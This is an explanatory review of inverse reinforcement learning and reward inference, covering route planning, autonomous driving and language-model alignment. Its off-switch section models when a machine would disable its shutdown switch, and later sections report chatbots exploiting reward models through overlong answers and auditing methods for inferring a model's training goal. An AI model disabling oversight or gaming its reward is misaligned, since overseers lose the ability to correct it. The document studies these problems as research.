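On a grid of 25 cells, the expert walked from one corner to the opposite one. With λ = 0.001, the method gave high rewards to cells far from the goal and inferred that the expert believed in impossible diagonal moves towards it. With λ = 0.5 or 10, it gave high rewards only near the goal and inferred fewer impossible moves. Wei and colleagues also tested two versions of the method on simulated robots, using ten expert trajectories and recordings of other behaviour. Their methods had the best scores in six of nine settings.

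In those tests, however, the experts were well-trained programs and the prior favoured accurate beliefs. The scores show that the method can imitate a competent expert from limited data, but not that it can discover a person's false beliefs. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased experts to future work. The method also returns a MAP estimate instead of a full posterior.

### Rewards with memory and experts who teach

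An expert can look irrational because the analyst's reward function cannot represent the goal. Someone fetching coffee walks to the coffee machine and then to the office, which is only worth visiting with coffee in hand. No reward that depends on location alone can explain this. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, add a small memory called a reward machine, which records facts such as whether the person has coffee. Combining the location with the memory gives an ordinary MDP, to which they apply the Boltzmann likelihood. They search for the most probable reward machine because it is unclear what averaging several would mean.

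| Task | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge without being wet | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deliver coffee, with strong coffee worth double | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner did better than the expert on the coffee tasks because the simulated expert sometimes made mistakes. But Topper and colleagues gave the method the number of memory states and the list of possible reward values, and they set β to 50 by hand. Each task had between 100 and 1,000 demonstration runs. The method relaxes the assumption about what the expert can want but keeps the usual one about how the expert acts.

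Experts may also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study first presented in 2016, model a teacher who chooses a demonstration according to how strongly it would convince an observer of the true reward:

P(demonstration | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | demonstration)^α

A larger α describes a teacher who tries harder to be clear. In one experiment, 60 people moved to one of three goals on a grid, either to win points for themselves or to show a partner where the goal was. For two of the goals, one direction of approach made the destination clearer. On average, people showing a partner the goal took that approach in 1.82 of three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for people playing for points.

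In a second experiment with 60 people, some coloured tiles cost points and others were safe. People who were teaching took detours over the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops. Ho and colleagues found that a standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from these demonstrations than from efficient ones, even though a detour over orange tiles, taken literally, suggests that the person likes orange.

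A learner that uses the teaching model has to know that the expert is teaching and what kind of observer the expert has in mind. The model also failed to predict that people who were teaching would swerve more than the others when the goal was in the corner.

### Learning the link from examples

The last fix replaces the hand-written model of the expert with data. Schwarzer and colleagues collect many tasks for which they know the true reward and have recordings of how a person or program behaved. Their method, supervised reward inference (SRI), trains a neural network on these tasks to predict the reward of any state from a few recordings of behaviour. If the training data included enough drivers who preferred the road but took the grass 60 per cent of the time, the network could learn to infer a preference for the road from this pattern.

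Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the predictions converge to the mean of the posterior over rewards. The mean is enough to maximise expected return but not to guard against the worst cases. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds it, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only gestured by reaching towards the goal. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL scored 0 or below, as expected, since no demonstration showed the task.

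SRI had learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true rewards. Other tests used demonstrations in which the arm circled around a wrong position, and varied the amount of training data:

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching a goal | Picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
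| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

When the labelled states left gaps, SRI sometimes inferred high rewards in places where they did not belong, and the policy exploited them.

A version of SRI inferred accurate rewards on a set of small grids from six kinds of biased expert and from noisy versions of each. In every case, it did at least as well as a 2019 method by Shah and colleagues, which first learns a model of the expert and then uses that model to infer the reward.

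The demonstrators in these tests were programs, and the true rewards came from the simulator. With human demonstrators, someone has to supply the rewards, for example by assigning tasks with known goals. But people may drive differently when following instructions than when free to choose, and the network could still infer the wrong reward for a driver whose habits are missing from the training data.

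## Which tasks call for a policy, a reward or a distribution

Behavioural cloning is worth trying first if the system will face the same situations as the demonstrator, because it uses no model of the expert that could be wrong.

### Repeating a task in the same setting

In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review methods that learn from recorded journeys and daily schedules. They consider cloning suitable for predicting a traveller's next road or activity, as long as the predictions stay close to the recorded states and actions. In one of their examples, Drchal and colleagues (2019) used supervised learning to generate daily schedules for a whole region's population. The schedules only had to resemble real ones, so Drchal and colleagues didn't need to know why people travelled as they did.

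Factory work is often similar. Gammelli and colleagues describe production lines where engineers arrange everything to avoid surprises, and human supervisors step in if one occurs. A copied movement should keep working there as long as the parts arrive in the same positions. In the action chunking study described earlier, simulated robots learned by cloning to handle objects.

A cloned policy that predicts single actions well can still fail at a long task. If it chooses the right road at 99 per cent of junctions, it has only a 37 per cent chance of reproducing a route with 100 junctions. Tran and colleagues therefore recommend testing whole trips as well as individual choices.

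City driving is only partly a repeated task, since the traffic is different each time. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested several planners in 7,051 simulated scenes based on real driving in Las Vegas. A network trained by imitation followed the human driver's path with an average error of 3.9 metres, compared with 3.8 for their own planner. However, it caused collisions in about 5 per cent of the scenes, compared with 1 per cent for their planner. Dangerous moments are rare in recordings of good drivers, so a network trained by imitation has few examples of how to handle them.

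### Moving a reward to a new maze or a new body

In 2017, Fu and colleagues used AIRL to infer a reward in one environment, then trained a new policy on that reward in another. These are the best-known tests of whether a learned reward still works after the environment changes.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze. The demonstrations went around the left side of a wall, but in the new maze the agent had to go around the right. Only the version of AIRL whose reward depended on the state alone reached the goal consistently. When the reward could also depend on the action, it favored the old path, which was now blocked.

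The other test changed the agent's body. The demonstrations came from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it had to move differently.

| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| Policy copied by GAIL from the healthy ant | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |

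On the healthy ant, GAIL scored 1,359, close to the expert's 1,538. After the change to the ant's body, GAIL's policy did not move the ant forward at all, while the policy trained on AIRL's reward turned the ant around and made it crawl with its hind legs. That policy still scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward.

Later researchers have had mixed results with AIRL. *f-IRL* (2020) could not match AIRL's published score for the ant using Fu and colleagues' code, though its own method did produce a crawling ant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used one reinforcement learning algorithm to infer the reward and another to train the new policy. It repeated the maze and disabled-ant tests, added an ant with legs twice as long, and reported better transfer than behavioural cloning. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' tests, described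 earlier, AIRL with demonstrations from a single environment performed much worse than the expert. A reward can therefore remain useful after a change that makes a copied policy useless, but often only partly.

### Choosing routes in Google Maps

A route planner gets a new destination with every request, even if the roads stay the same. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes the 360-million-parameter reward function mentioned at the start. The road network has 200 million states, and the data came from two weeks of trips by people using the app's navigation.

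The reward gives each road segment a penalty based on features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. Barnes and colleagues counted a recommended route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. The table shows results for nine cities, on trips from dates they had not used for training.

| How the system scores a route | Cars | Mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|
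| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weights on the features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate learned value for every segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and separate values | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Worldwide, the learned reward raised the share of exact matches for cars from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 16 per cent. The 24 per cent gain often quoted with it is for mopeds and scooters and covers only the nine cities, because worldwide data for them were not available.

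Much of the improvement came from learning a separate reward for each road segment, which also corrects mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The system learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. That reward reflects a map error more than drivers' preferences, and it would not help score a newly built road.

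Barnes and colleagues learned a reward rather than a policy because a reward needs a much smaller table. A policy depends on the destination, so a full table would need an entry for every pair of current segment and destination, or about 4 × 10¹⁶ entries. The reward needs only one entry for each possible move in the network. The system can compute and store these entries once, then use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request.

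The service also had little need for a distribution. It recommends the route with the highest reward, and the mean reward is enough to maximise expected return. A poor recommendation usually delays a driver by only a few minutes. The study did not test whether a distribution would help, because its version of Bayesian IRL returned only the MAP estimate. With the same features, that version matched 49.9 per cent of car routes, maximum entropy IRL 50.1 per cent, and Barnes and colleagues' own method 50.3 per cent. The choice of IRL method therefore mattered far less than what the reward could represent.

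These tests used new trips on a familiar network, so they do not show how drivers would respond to a new toll or a closed bridge. Tran and colleagues add that the platform selected the observed routes, so they may not reveal what people in general prefer. They searched the literature up to August 2026 and found much stronger evidence for planning on large networks than for transfer between networks or predicting responses to real changes in transport policy.

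### Driving in real traffic

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a learned reward to control a car on the Las Vegas Strip. Their system, DriveIRL, repeats three steps:

1. A hand-written program proposes 50 to 150 paths that follow the route with different accelerations.
2. A safety filter removes any path that would bring the car within 1.5 metres of a vehicle ahead, assuming that the other vehicles brake hard and the car starts braking a second later.
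3. A neural network scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

Phan-Minh and colleagues learned only the scoring network, which has about 88,700 parameters. They trained it by maximum entropy IRL on part of a 556-hour dataset of expert driving. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the rules of the test required it. These distances are too short to give a reliable takeover rate.

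Tomov and colleagues later drove much further with DriveIRL and its successor, TreeIRL. TreeIRL replaces the fixed list of proposals with a tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and keeps 100 promising ones. A hand-written reward guides the search by penalising collisions and sudden movements. A network trained on data from 1,360 hours of driving then picks the most human-like path.

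| Planner | Miles driven | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL without filter | 64 | 45 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 88 | 13 | 6.8 |
| Tree search alone | 116 | 15 | 7.7 |
| TreeIRL | 268 | 15 | 17.9 |

In the last two rows, adding the learned reward to the tree search more than doubled the distance between takeovers and raised the distance between uncomfortable moments from 1.4 to 2.4 miles. But there were few takeovers, and each depended on the safety driver's judgement. When Tomov and colleagues simulated what would have happened without the takeovers, they found that many had not been needed to avoid a collision. The planners also differed much less in simulation. TreeIRL had front collisions in 3 per cent of the detailed simulations, compared with 4 per cent for tree search alone and 5 per cent for unfiltered DriveIRL.

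In both systems, hand-written rules remove or avoid most dangerous paths before the system uses the learned reward to choose one. This limits the damage a wrong reward can do, which is probably why a single reward was good enough. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticises large applications of IRL, including DriveIRL and Google Maps, for generally learning only a point estimate. Neither driving study tested a distribution, so it is unknown whether one would have prevented any of the takeovers.

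### Measuring what people value

In reward learning, the reward is the result, so a researcher also has to report how uncertain the estimate is. Transport economists, for example, want to know how much people will pay to save time.

Suppose a toll road costs £4 and saves 12 minutes, and a driver takes it on 60 days out of 100. In a softmax model with β = 1 and rewards in pounds, the toll road's net reward is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or £0.41. The 12 minutes must therefore be worth £4.41 to the driver, or about £22 an hour. With a flat prior, the posterior for the hourly value has a standard deviation of about £1, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly £20 to £24.

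This interval is correct only if the model is correct. With β = 0.25, the same choices imply a value of about £28 an hour. The analyst can test which β fits better by observing the driver at a different toll. If the toll rises to £6, the driver should take the road on about 17 per cent of days with β = 1 and about 48 per cent with β = 0.25. A biologist could do the same with a foraging animal by varying both the amount of food and the distance to it.

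People also do not always have the options that the analyst assumes. If the toll road was closed on 20 of the 40 days when the driver avoided it, the estimate rises to about £25, which is outside the original interval. Tran and colleagues warn that an unused road may be unattractive, unavailable or missing from the data. They conclude that analysts can estimate the value of time from recorded routes only if they have modelled the available options correctly and fixed the scale of the reward. The size of a reward from a neural network does not measure value in this sense.

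Missing data also call for a distribution, even before anyone infers a reward. If a phone loses its signal for part of a trip, filling the gap with the most likely route would hide the uncertainty about which route the person took. Tran and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Mai and colleagues that instead adds up the probabilities of all possible routes through the gap.

Readable results can also look more certain than they are. In a 2026 study of travel-survey data from Singapore, Liang and colleagues converted a learned policy into simple decision rules. Tran and colleagues point out that such rules may accurately describe the learned policy but not what the travellers valued.

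A Bayesian method does not guarantee good error bars. AVRIL's distributions, for example, are often too narrow. Researchers can also sometimes get error bars without a Bayesian method. In the toll example, a classical confidence interval would be almost the same as the posterior interval, because there is plenty of data and the model allows only one explanation. A posterior is more useful when several explanations remain, as in the gravel example.

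### Letting a person stop the machine

The safety drivers in Las Vegas could take control regardless of what the car's planner had calculated, but a machine that can disable its own off switch could prevent people from shutting it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

In their model, the machine tries to maximise the value of the outcome for a person, but is uncertain what that value is. It has three options:

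- Act at once, so that the person cannot intervene.
- Switch itself off, which has a value of 0.
- Announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or press the switch.

Suppose a vehicle is about to cross gravel, and this time there is no road. The vehicle assigns probability 0.9 to crossing being worth 3 and probability 0.1 to it being worth −8. Crossing at once is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 8 = 1.9 on average. If the person knows the true value and presses the switch only when crossing would do harm, waiting is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average. The vehicle therefore gains an average of 0.8 by leaving the switch alone.

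Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better when the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. The benefit comes from the information in the person's decision. A vehicle that treated the mean of 1.9 as certain would gain nothing by waiting, and would lose something if there were any chance that the person would press the switch.

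#### What happens as the machine becomes more certain

One objection is that this incentive fades as the machine learns. The table shows how the value of each option changes as the probability of harm falls. In the last column, the person chooses according to a softmax with β = 1, and so sometimes makes mistakes.

| Probability that crossing is harmful | Cross at once | Wait, person never mistaken | Wait, person sometimes mistaken |
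|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 2.70 | 2.57 |
| 0.01 | 2.89 | 2.97 | 2.83 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.86 |

With a person who sometimes makes mistakes, the vehicle waits only when the probability of harm is above about 0.017, so it waits at 0.1 but not at 0.01. Below that threshold, the expected loss from being stopped unnecessarily is greater than the expected gain from being stopped when it should be.

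For a machine whose beliefs about the value U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the general formula

gain from waiting = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and π′ is its slope. A correction means the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is very uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on the true value. The second term is what the machine would lose if corrections were random, for example if lightning set off the switch.

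Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine should sometimes act without waiting for permission. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. If the machine is right to be confident, it loses little by acting without permission.

The danger is that a machine could mistake a bad habit for a preference, as in the earlier driving example, and become almost certain of the wrong reward. It would then have almost no reason to wait for a person who knew better.

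A designer could try to prevent this by making the machine less certain than the evidence justifies. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this increased the machine's incentive to wait but made it less useful, because it became worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from. They conclude that designers should represent the machine's uncertainty accurately.

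#### When the model of the person is wrong

The vehicle's decision also depends on its estimate of the person's reliability. With a 0.1 probability of harm, it waits only if it estimates that the person errs less than about 23 per cent of the time. If it wrongly estimates the error rate at 30 per cent, it values waiting at 1.65 and crosses at once, even if the person never makes a mistake. With a 0.01 probability of harm, the 23 per cent threshold falls to 2.6 per cent.

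*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that it is usually unrealistic to assume normal distributions and softmax errors. It works out the machine's choice for any beliefs about the value and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. This makes the theory more general, but a designer still needs an accurate model of the person.

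The original game also assumes the machine can learn about the reward only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another source of information could remove the incentive. If the vehicle could disable the switch, test the gravel safely and then decide, its expected reward would also be 2.7, without the risk of the person making a mistake.

A later model, from *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), includes the step in which the machine learns what the person wants. The person first communicates a preference, which the machine uses to estimate the value of acting. If the person is fully rational, the machine never disables the switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and it may disable the switch even then. The result supports keeping a distribution over rewards, but it assumes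 that the person and the machine both know the prior, which is unlikely in practice.

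## Demonstrations and reward inference in language models

Chatbot developers also train their models on demonstrations. A person or a stronger model writes a good answer to a prompt, and supervised fine-tuning adjusts the chatbot to make each token (a word or part of a word) of that answer more probable. This is behavioural cloning, which produces a policy.

Many developers then train a reward model, a network that scores each answer. It is usually a point estimate, and it usually learns from people's preferences between two answers to the same prompt instead of from demonstrations. The standard likelihood for these preferences, Bradley–Terry, is the same softmax that Bayesian REX applied to ranked game recordings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot then learns to produce high-scoring answers, while a penalty limits how far it moves from the original model.

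Distributions over rewards are less common. Developers can approximate one with an ensemble of reward models or compute a posterior over the weights of a single model.

### Text as a decision process

Text generation can be modelled as an MDP in two ways. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the state and the complete answer as a single action, so the task has only one step.

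In both versions, the transitions are known and deterministic. Adding "road" to "take the" always produces "take the road". So nobody has to estimate transition probabilities, and chance events like the extra traffic jam in the commuting example cannot distort the inferred reward. The transitions stop being known and deterministic when the chatbot has to wait for a user's reply or a search result. In the one-step version, as in the gravel example, testing a candidate reward requires no planning.

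Finding the best answer is still hard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. If κ is the strength of the penalty in RLHF, the best policy has a simple form:

π(answer | prompt) ∝ π₀(answer | prompt) exp(reward / κ)

where π₀ is the original model. But turning this into probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer. Developers therefore either sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or use reinforcement learning.

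The same formula makes the inverse problem easier for someone with access to both models. Suppose κ is 0.1, and training raises the probability of answer A from 0.02 to 0.06 and lowers that of answer B from 0.04 to 0.02. If training has reached the best policy, the reward of A exceeds that of B by 0.1 × (log 3 + log 2), or about 0.18. A constant for each prompt remains unknown, so we cannot tell from this calculation whether the chatbot did better on one prompt than on another.

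More ambiguity about the reward remains when each token is a separate action. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state helped for the robot, but it does not help in the same way here. The state is the text so far, which already includes the last action.

### Learning one reward from model answers

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, infer an explicit reward from demonstrations alone. Their method, PARED, is a version of GAIL that compares answers by a few named features:

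1. Describe each answer by eight numbers: its length, the shares of five topics in it, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model.
2. Train a classifier to tell the demonstrations from the chatbot's own answers.
3. Use the logarithm of the probability that an answer is a demonstration as its reward.
4. Improve the chatbot by reinforcement learning, and keep refitting the classifier to its recent answers.

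The classifier uses the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 weights, which a developer can inspect. The reward cannot capture anything about the demonstrations that these features leave out.

Despite the title, a language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the demonstrations. They were 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children, and PARED learned a separate reward for each audience. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared each trained chatbot with its original version on 400 new prompts per audience. The table shows how often Gemini preferred the trained chatbot, excluding ties. "After" means after supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

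| Method | Qwen 3B | Qwen 3B, after | Gemma 4B | Gemma 4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | | 50.1% | |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| Average of helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, and here the demonstration is the preferred answer in each pair. The third method also uses reinforcement learning, but its reward is the plain average of two of PARED's features.

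For Qwen, PARED was most useful as a second stage after fine-tuning, and without that first stage it did worse than cloning. With only 500 demonstrations, however, PARED beat cloning alone (57.9 per cent) both without prior fine-tuning (64.6 per cent) and with it (65.5 per cent). For Gemma, the plain average of the features beat PARED by 14 points after fine-tuning, so learning feature weights from demonstrations gave no advantage in that case. On a different set of prompts and demonstrations, Qwen did better with PARED alone (71.7 per cent) than with cloning followed by PARED (66.6 per cent).

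The gain after fine-tuning does not seem to come from closer imitation. As PARED trained the fine-tuned Qwen model, the model's answers moved further from the demonstrations on the eight features, with a standard measure of distance rising from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The judge may have liked some quality that the reward raised above its level in the demonstrations.

The classifier may also have learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. In a separate test, it scored a demonstration higher than an answer by another model, GPT-OSS-20B, 87.5 per cent of the time. The figure was only 67.6 per cent when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions about the audience and one without. When the inferred reward was used to pick the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers, that answer beat a randomly chosen one in 58.2 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties.

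### Reconstructing what a model learned to pursue

An overseer may want to infer the reward that a finished model was trained with. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then took non-toxic text from the trained models as demonstrations and toxic text from the original models as contrasts, and looked for a single reward that separated the two by a wide margin. This reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in the original model's internal representation of a text.

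The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also used them to train new models, whose toxicity was similar to or lower than that of models trained on the true reward.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the method reconstructed the training goal. The recovered rewards agreed with the toxicity labels slightly better than the true training reward did, whereas a faithful reconstruction would reproduce the true reward's mistakes. The method also compared non-toxic text with toxic text, so the choice of examples already revealed what the developers had rewarded. An overseer who did not know this could not have chosen the examples this way.

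*The Alignment Auditor* infers a distribution instead, and its pairs do not need toxicity labels. It works as follows:

1. For each prompt, generate one answer with the trained model and one with the original model, and treat the trained model's answer as preferred.
2. Start from a Gaussian prior over the reward weights, and use the Bradley–Terry likelihood and variational inference to approximate the posterior.
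3. Repeat this for five batches of pairs, with each posterior serving as the next prior.
4. Check whether the uncertainty rises for unusual texts.
5. Train the original model on the posterior mean, and compare the result with training on the true reward.

Bou and colleagues applied this method to seven models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. For models trained to avoid toxic language, the inferred reward gave the trained model's answer the higher score in 75.2 per cent of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3 per cent for one with 8 billion. For models trained to be helpful, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 per cent.

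#### What the uncertainty tests show

In the most useful test, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and compared three signals for detecting the affected answers. The table shows how often each signal ranked an affected answer above an ordinary one, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Signal | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Variance of the reward across the posterior | 86–88% |
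| Mean reward | 63–71% |
| Score from a toxicity classifier | 55–58% |

The variance therefore gave a warning that a single reward did not. But a simpler check, based only on a text's distance from the training data, might have worked just as well, and the test did not include one. The variance had a correlation of 0.989 with this distance, which Bou and colleagues present as evidence that the model detects unfamiliar inputs. Much of this correlation follows from the algebra. When the reward is a weighted sum of features with Gaussian weights, its variance grows with the squares of the features, whether or not the posterior is accurate.

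Bou and colleagues also report that five rounds reduced the ambiguity far more than one. The logarithm of the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which measures the posterior's volume, was −196 after one round and −897 after five. The change looks large because the 1-billion-parameter Llama model represents a text with 2,048 numbers, each with its own weight. Spread evenly across the weights, it amounts to a fall of about 16 per cent in the standard deviation of each.

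Splitting the data into rounds should not matter by itself, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive together or in batches. The difference between the two versions came from the approximation if both used the same pairs, or from the extra data if the single round used fewer.

The calibration scores also need care, because the reported Brier score of 0.053 and the error rate of 24.8 per cent in ranking pairs cannot describe the same predictions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. This squared difference is at least 0.25 for each wrongly ranked pair, so the score should be at least 0.062. Adjusting the probabilities before computing the score might explain the discrepancy.

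Training on the inferred reward gave clearer results. The model trained on the posterior mean from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". When it was trained on the means from later rounds, its answers were fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. So a wide posterior was a reason to wait before training on its mean.

#### What an overseer can conclude

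*Insights from the Inverse* shows an overseer that some simple score separates a trained model's text from the original model's. *The Alignment Auditor* also flags texts for which that score is unreliable. Both methods need the original model for comparison and describe what changed between the two. If the original model already flattered its users and training left this unchanged, neither method would have a basis for assigning flattery a reward.

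The researchers in both studies had also chosen the training reward, so they could check their answers against it. Neither study tested whether the method can discover a goal that the overseer does not suspect. A goal that affects behaviour only in rare situations might not appear in the sampled text.

### AVA and its missing test of uncertainty

An earlier Bayesian method, AVA (approximated variational alignment), first appeared in 2024. Cai and colleagues created it by adapting AVRIL to text. They treated the language model's outputs as Q-values and added a second output that gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward after each token. One version learns from demonstrations and another from comparisons.

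One experiment used small GPT-2 reward models. The demonstration version was trained on only the preferred answer from each pair, while the standard Bradley–Terry model was trained on both answers.

| Task | AVA, demonstrations only | Bradley–Terry, full comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| Helpfulness | 69.8% | 69.4% |
| Summaries | 62.1% | 59.3% |

The percentages measure how often each model gave the preferred answer a higher reward. In these tests, reward models trained on demonstrations did about as well as those trained on comparisons. The choice of reward model mattered less for the final chatbot. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama 2 on rewards from the comparison version of AVA, its answers tied with those from Bradley–Terry training in 82 per cent of cases for harmlessness and 97 per cent for helpfulness.

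None of this depends on the width of AVA's reward distribution, because reinforcement learning used only the mean. The distribution is probably too narrow, as AVRIL's often is, because AVA's objective keeps the three terms used earlier to calculate AVRIL's variance, and the terms it adds for comparisons do not contain the variance. This is an inference from the formulas, and Cai and colleagues' experiments did not test it, since they measured the accuracy of the rewards and the quality of the answers.

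### Does a distribution prevent exploitation?

In an RLHF system, a chatbot can exploit errors in its reward model, as the idle Atari policies did in the tests of Bayesian REX. Wiliński and colleagues show how this happens with a single reward. PARED's classifier had learned that longer answers were more likely to be demonstrations. In one experiment, they stopped refitting the classifier and trained the fine-tuned Qwen model on the fixed reward.

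| | Fixed reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average length at the end of training | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Preferred to the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. By the end, the fixed classifier usually rated the chatbot's overlong answers as more expert-like than real demonstrations. Refitting solved the problem without a distribution over rewards, because length no longer distinguished good answers in the new data. Leaving length out of the features worked nearly as well, with the fixed reward scoring 83.7 per cent and the refitted one 84.6 per cent.

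A posterior fitted once to the original data might not have prevented this. Thousands of examples pointed the same way, so most plausible weights would probably have favoured length too, just as nearly all the sampled rewards favoured the idle policy in Seaquest.

#### Caution has to be added

Keeping a distribution over rewards does not by itself make a system cautious, even when the candidate rewards disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, which is purely theoretical, compares two ways of reducing a Gaussian distribution to one reward. A common Bayesian derivation of RLHF gives the mean plus the variance divided by 2κ, which would push the chatbot towards answers whose rewards are uncertain. Planning against an adversary who can shift the distribution gives the mean minus the same amount. For an answer with a mean reward of 1, a standard deviation of 1 and κ = 0.5, the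 results are 2 and 0 respectively.

Anyone using an ensemble of reward models must similarly choose how to combine them. According to the paper, cautious ways of combining them reduced exploitation in experiments from 2023, but members of an ensemble could still share the same errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes lowering a reward both where the members disagree and where human raters disagree.

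The size of the penalty is hard to set with a small ensemble, because with five members the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71 per cent. The Gaussian formula can also make the penalty too large. Suppose eight members score an answer at 1 and two score it at −3. With κ = 0.25, the formula gives about −5.5, lower than any member's score, while the exact cautious value is −2.6.

#### Cost compared with an ensemble

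Five separate reward models need five times the computation of one. A Bayesian last layer avoids most of the extra computation by keeping a posterior only over the final weights of a single network. It needs one pass through the network and a multiplication by a d × d matrix, where d is the number of features. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096 features, the matrix step takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion to process a single token. Ensembles can also save computation by sharing everything except the last layers.

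In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such a hybrid. Their reward model estimates the probability that a partly finished solution to a problem will reach the right answer. It learns from counts of successful attempts rather than from demonstrations. Twenty small reward networks share one 8-billion-parameter model, and another network estimates how reliable each is for the given problem. The method then shifts weight towards the lower estimates. For example, if two equally reliable networks estimate 0.6 and 0.7, the result is 0.61 instead of 0.65.

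The table shows average accuracy on four sets of problems with images when each method chose among 16 answers.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 51.8% |
| Majority vote | 54.3% |
| Single reward model | 55.0% |
| Ensemble without the caution step | 55.7% |
| Cautious ensemble with equal starting weights | 55.9% |
| Full method | 56.5% |

A cautious ensemble without the learned Bayesian weights achieved most of the gain over a single reward model. The weights added 0.5 to 0.8 points on each set of problems, about as much as results varied between training runs. They required little extra computation, and training took about 20 hours on four H100 processors.

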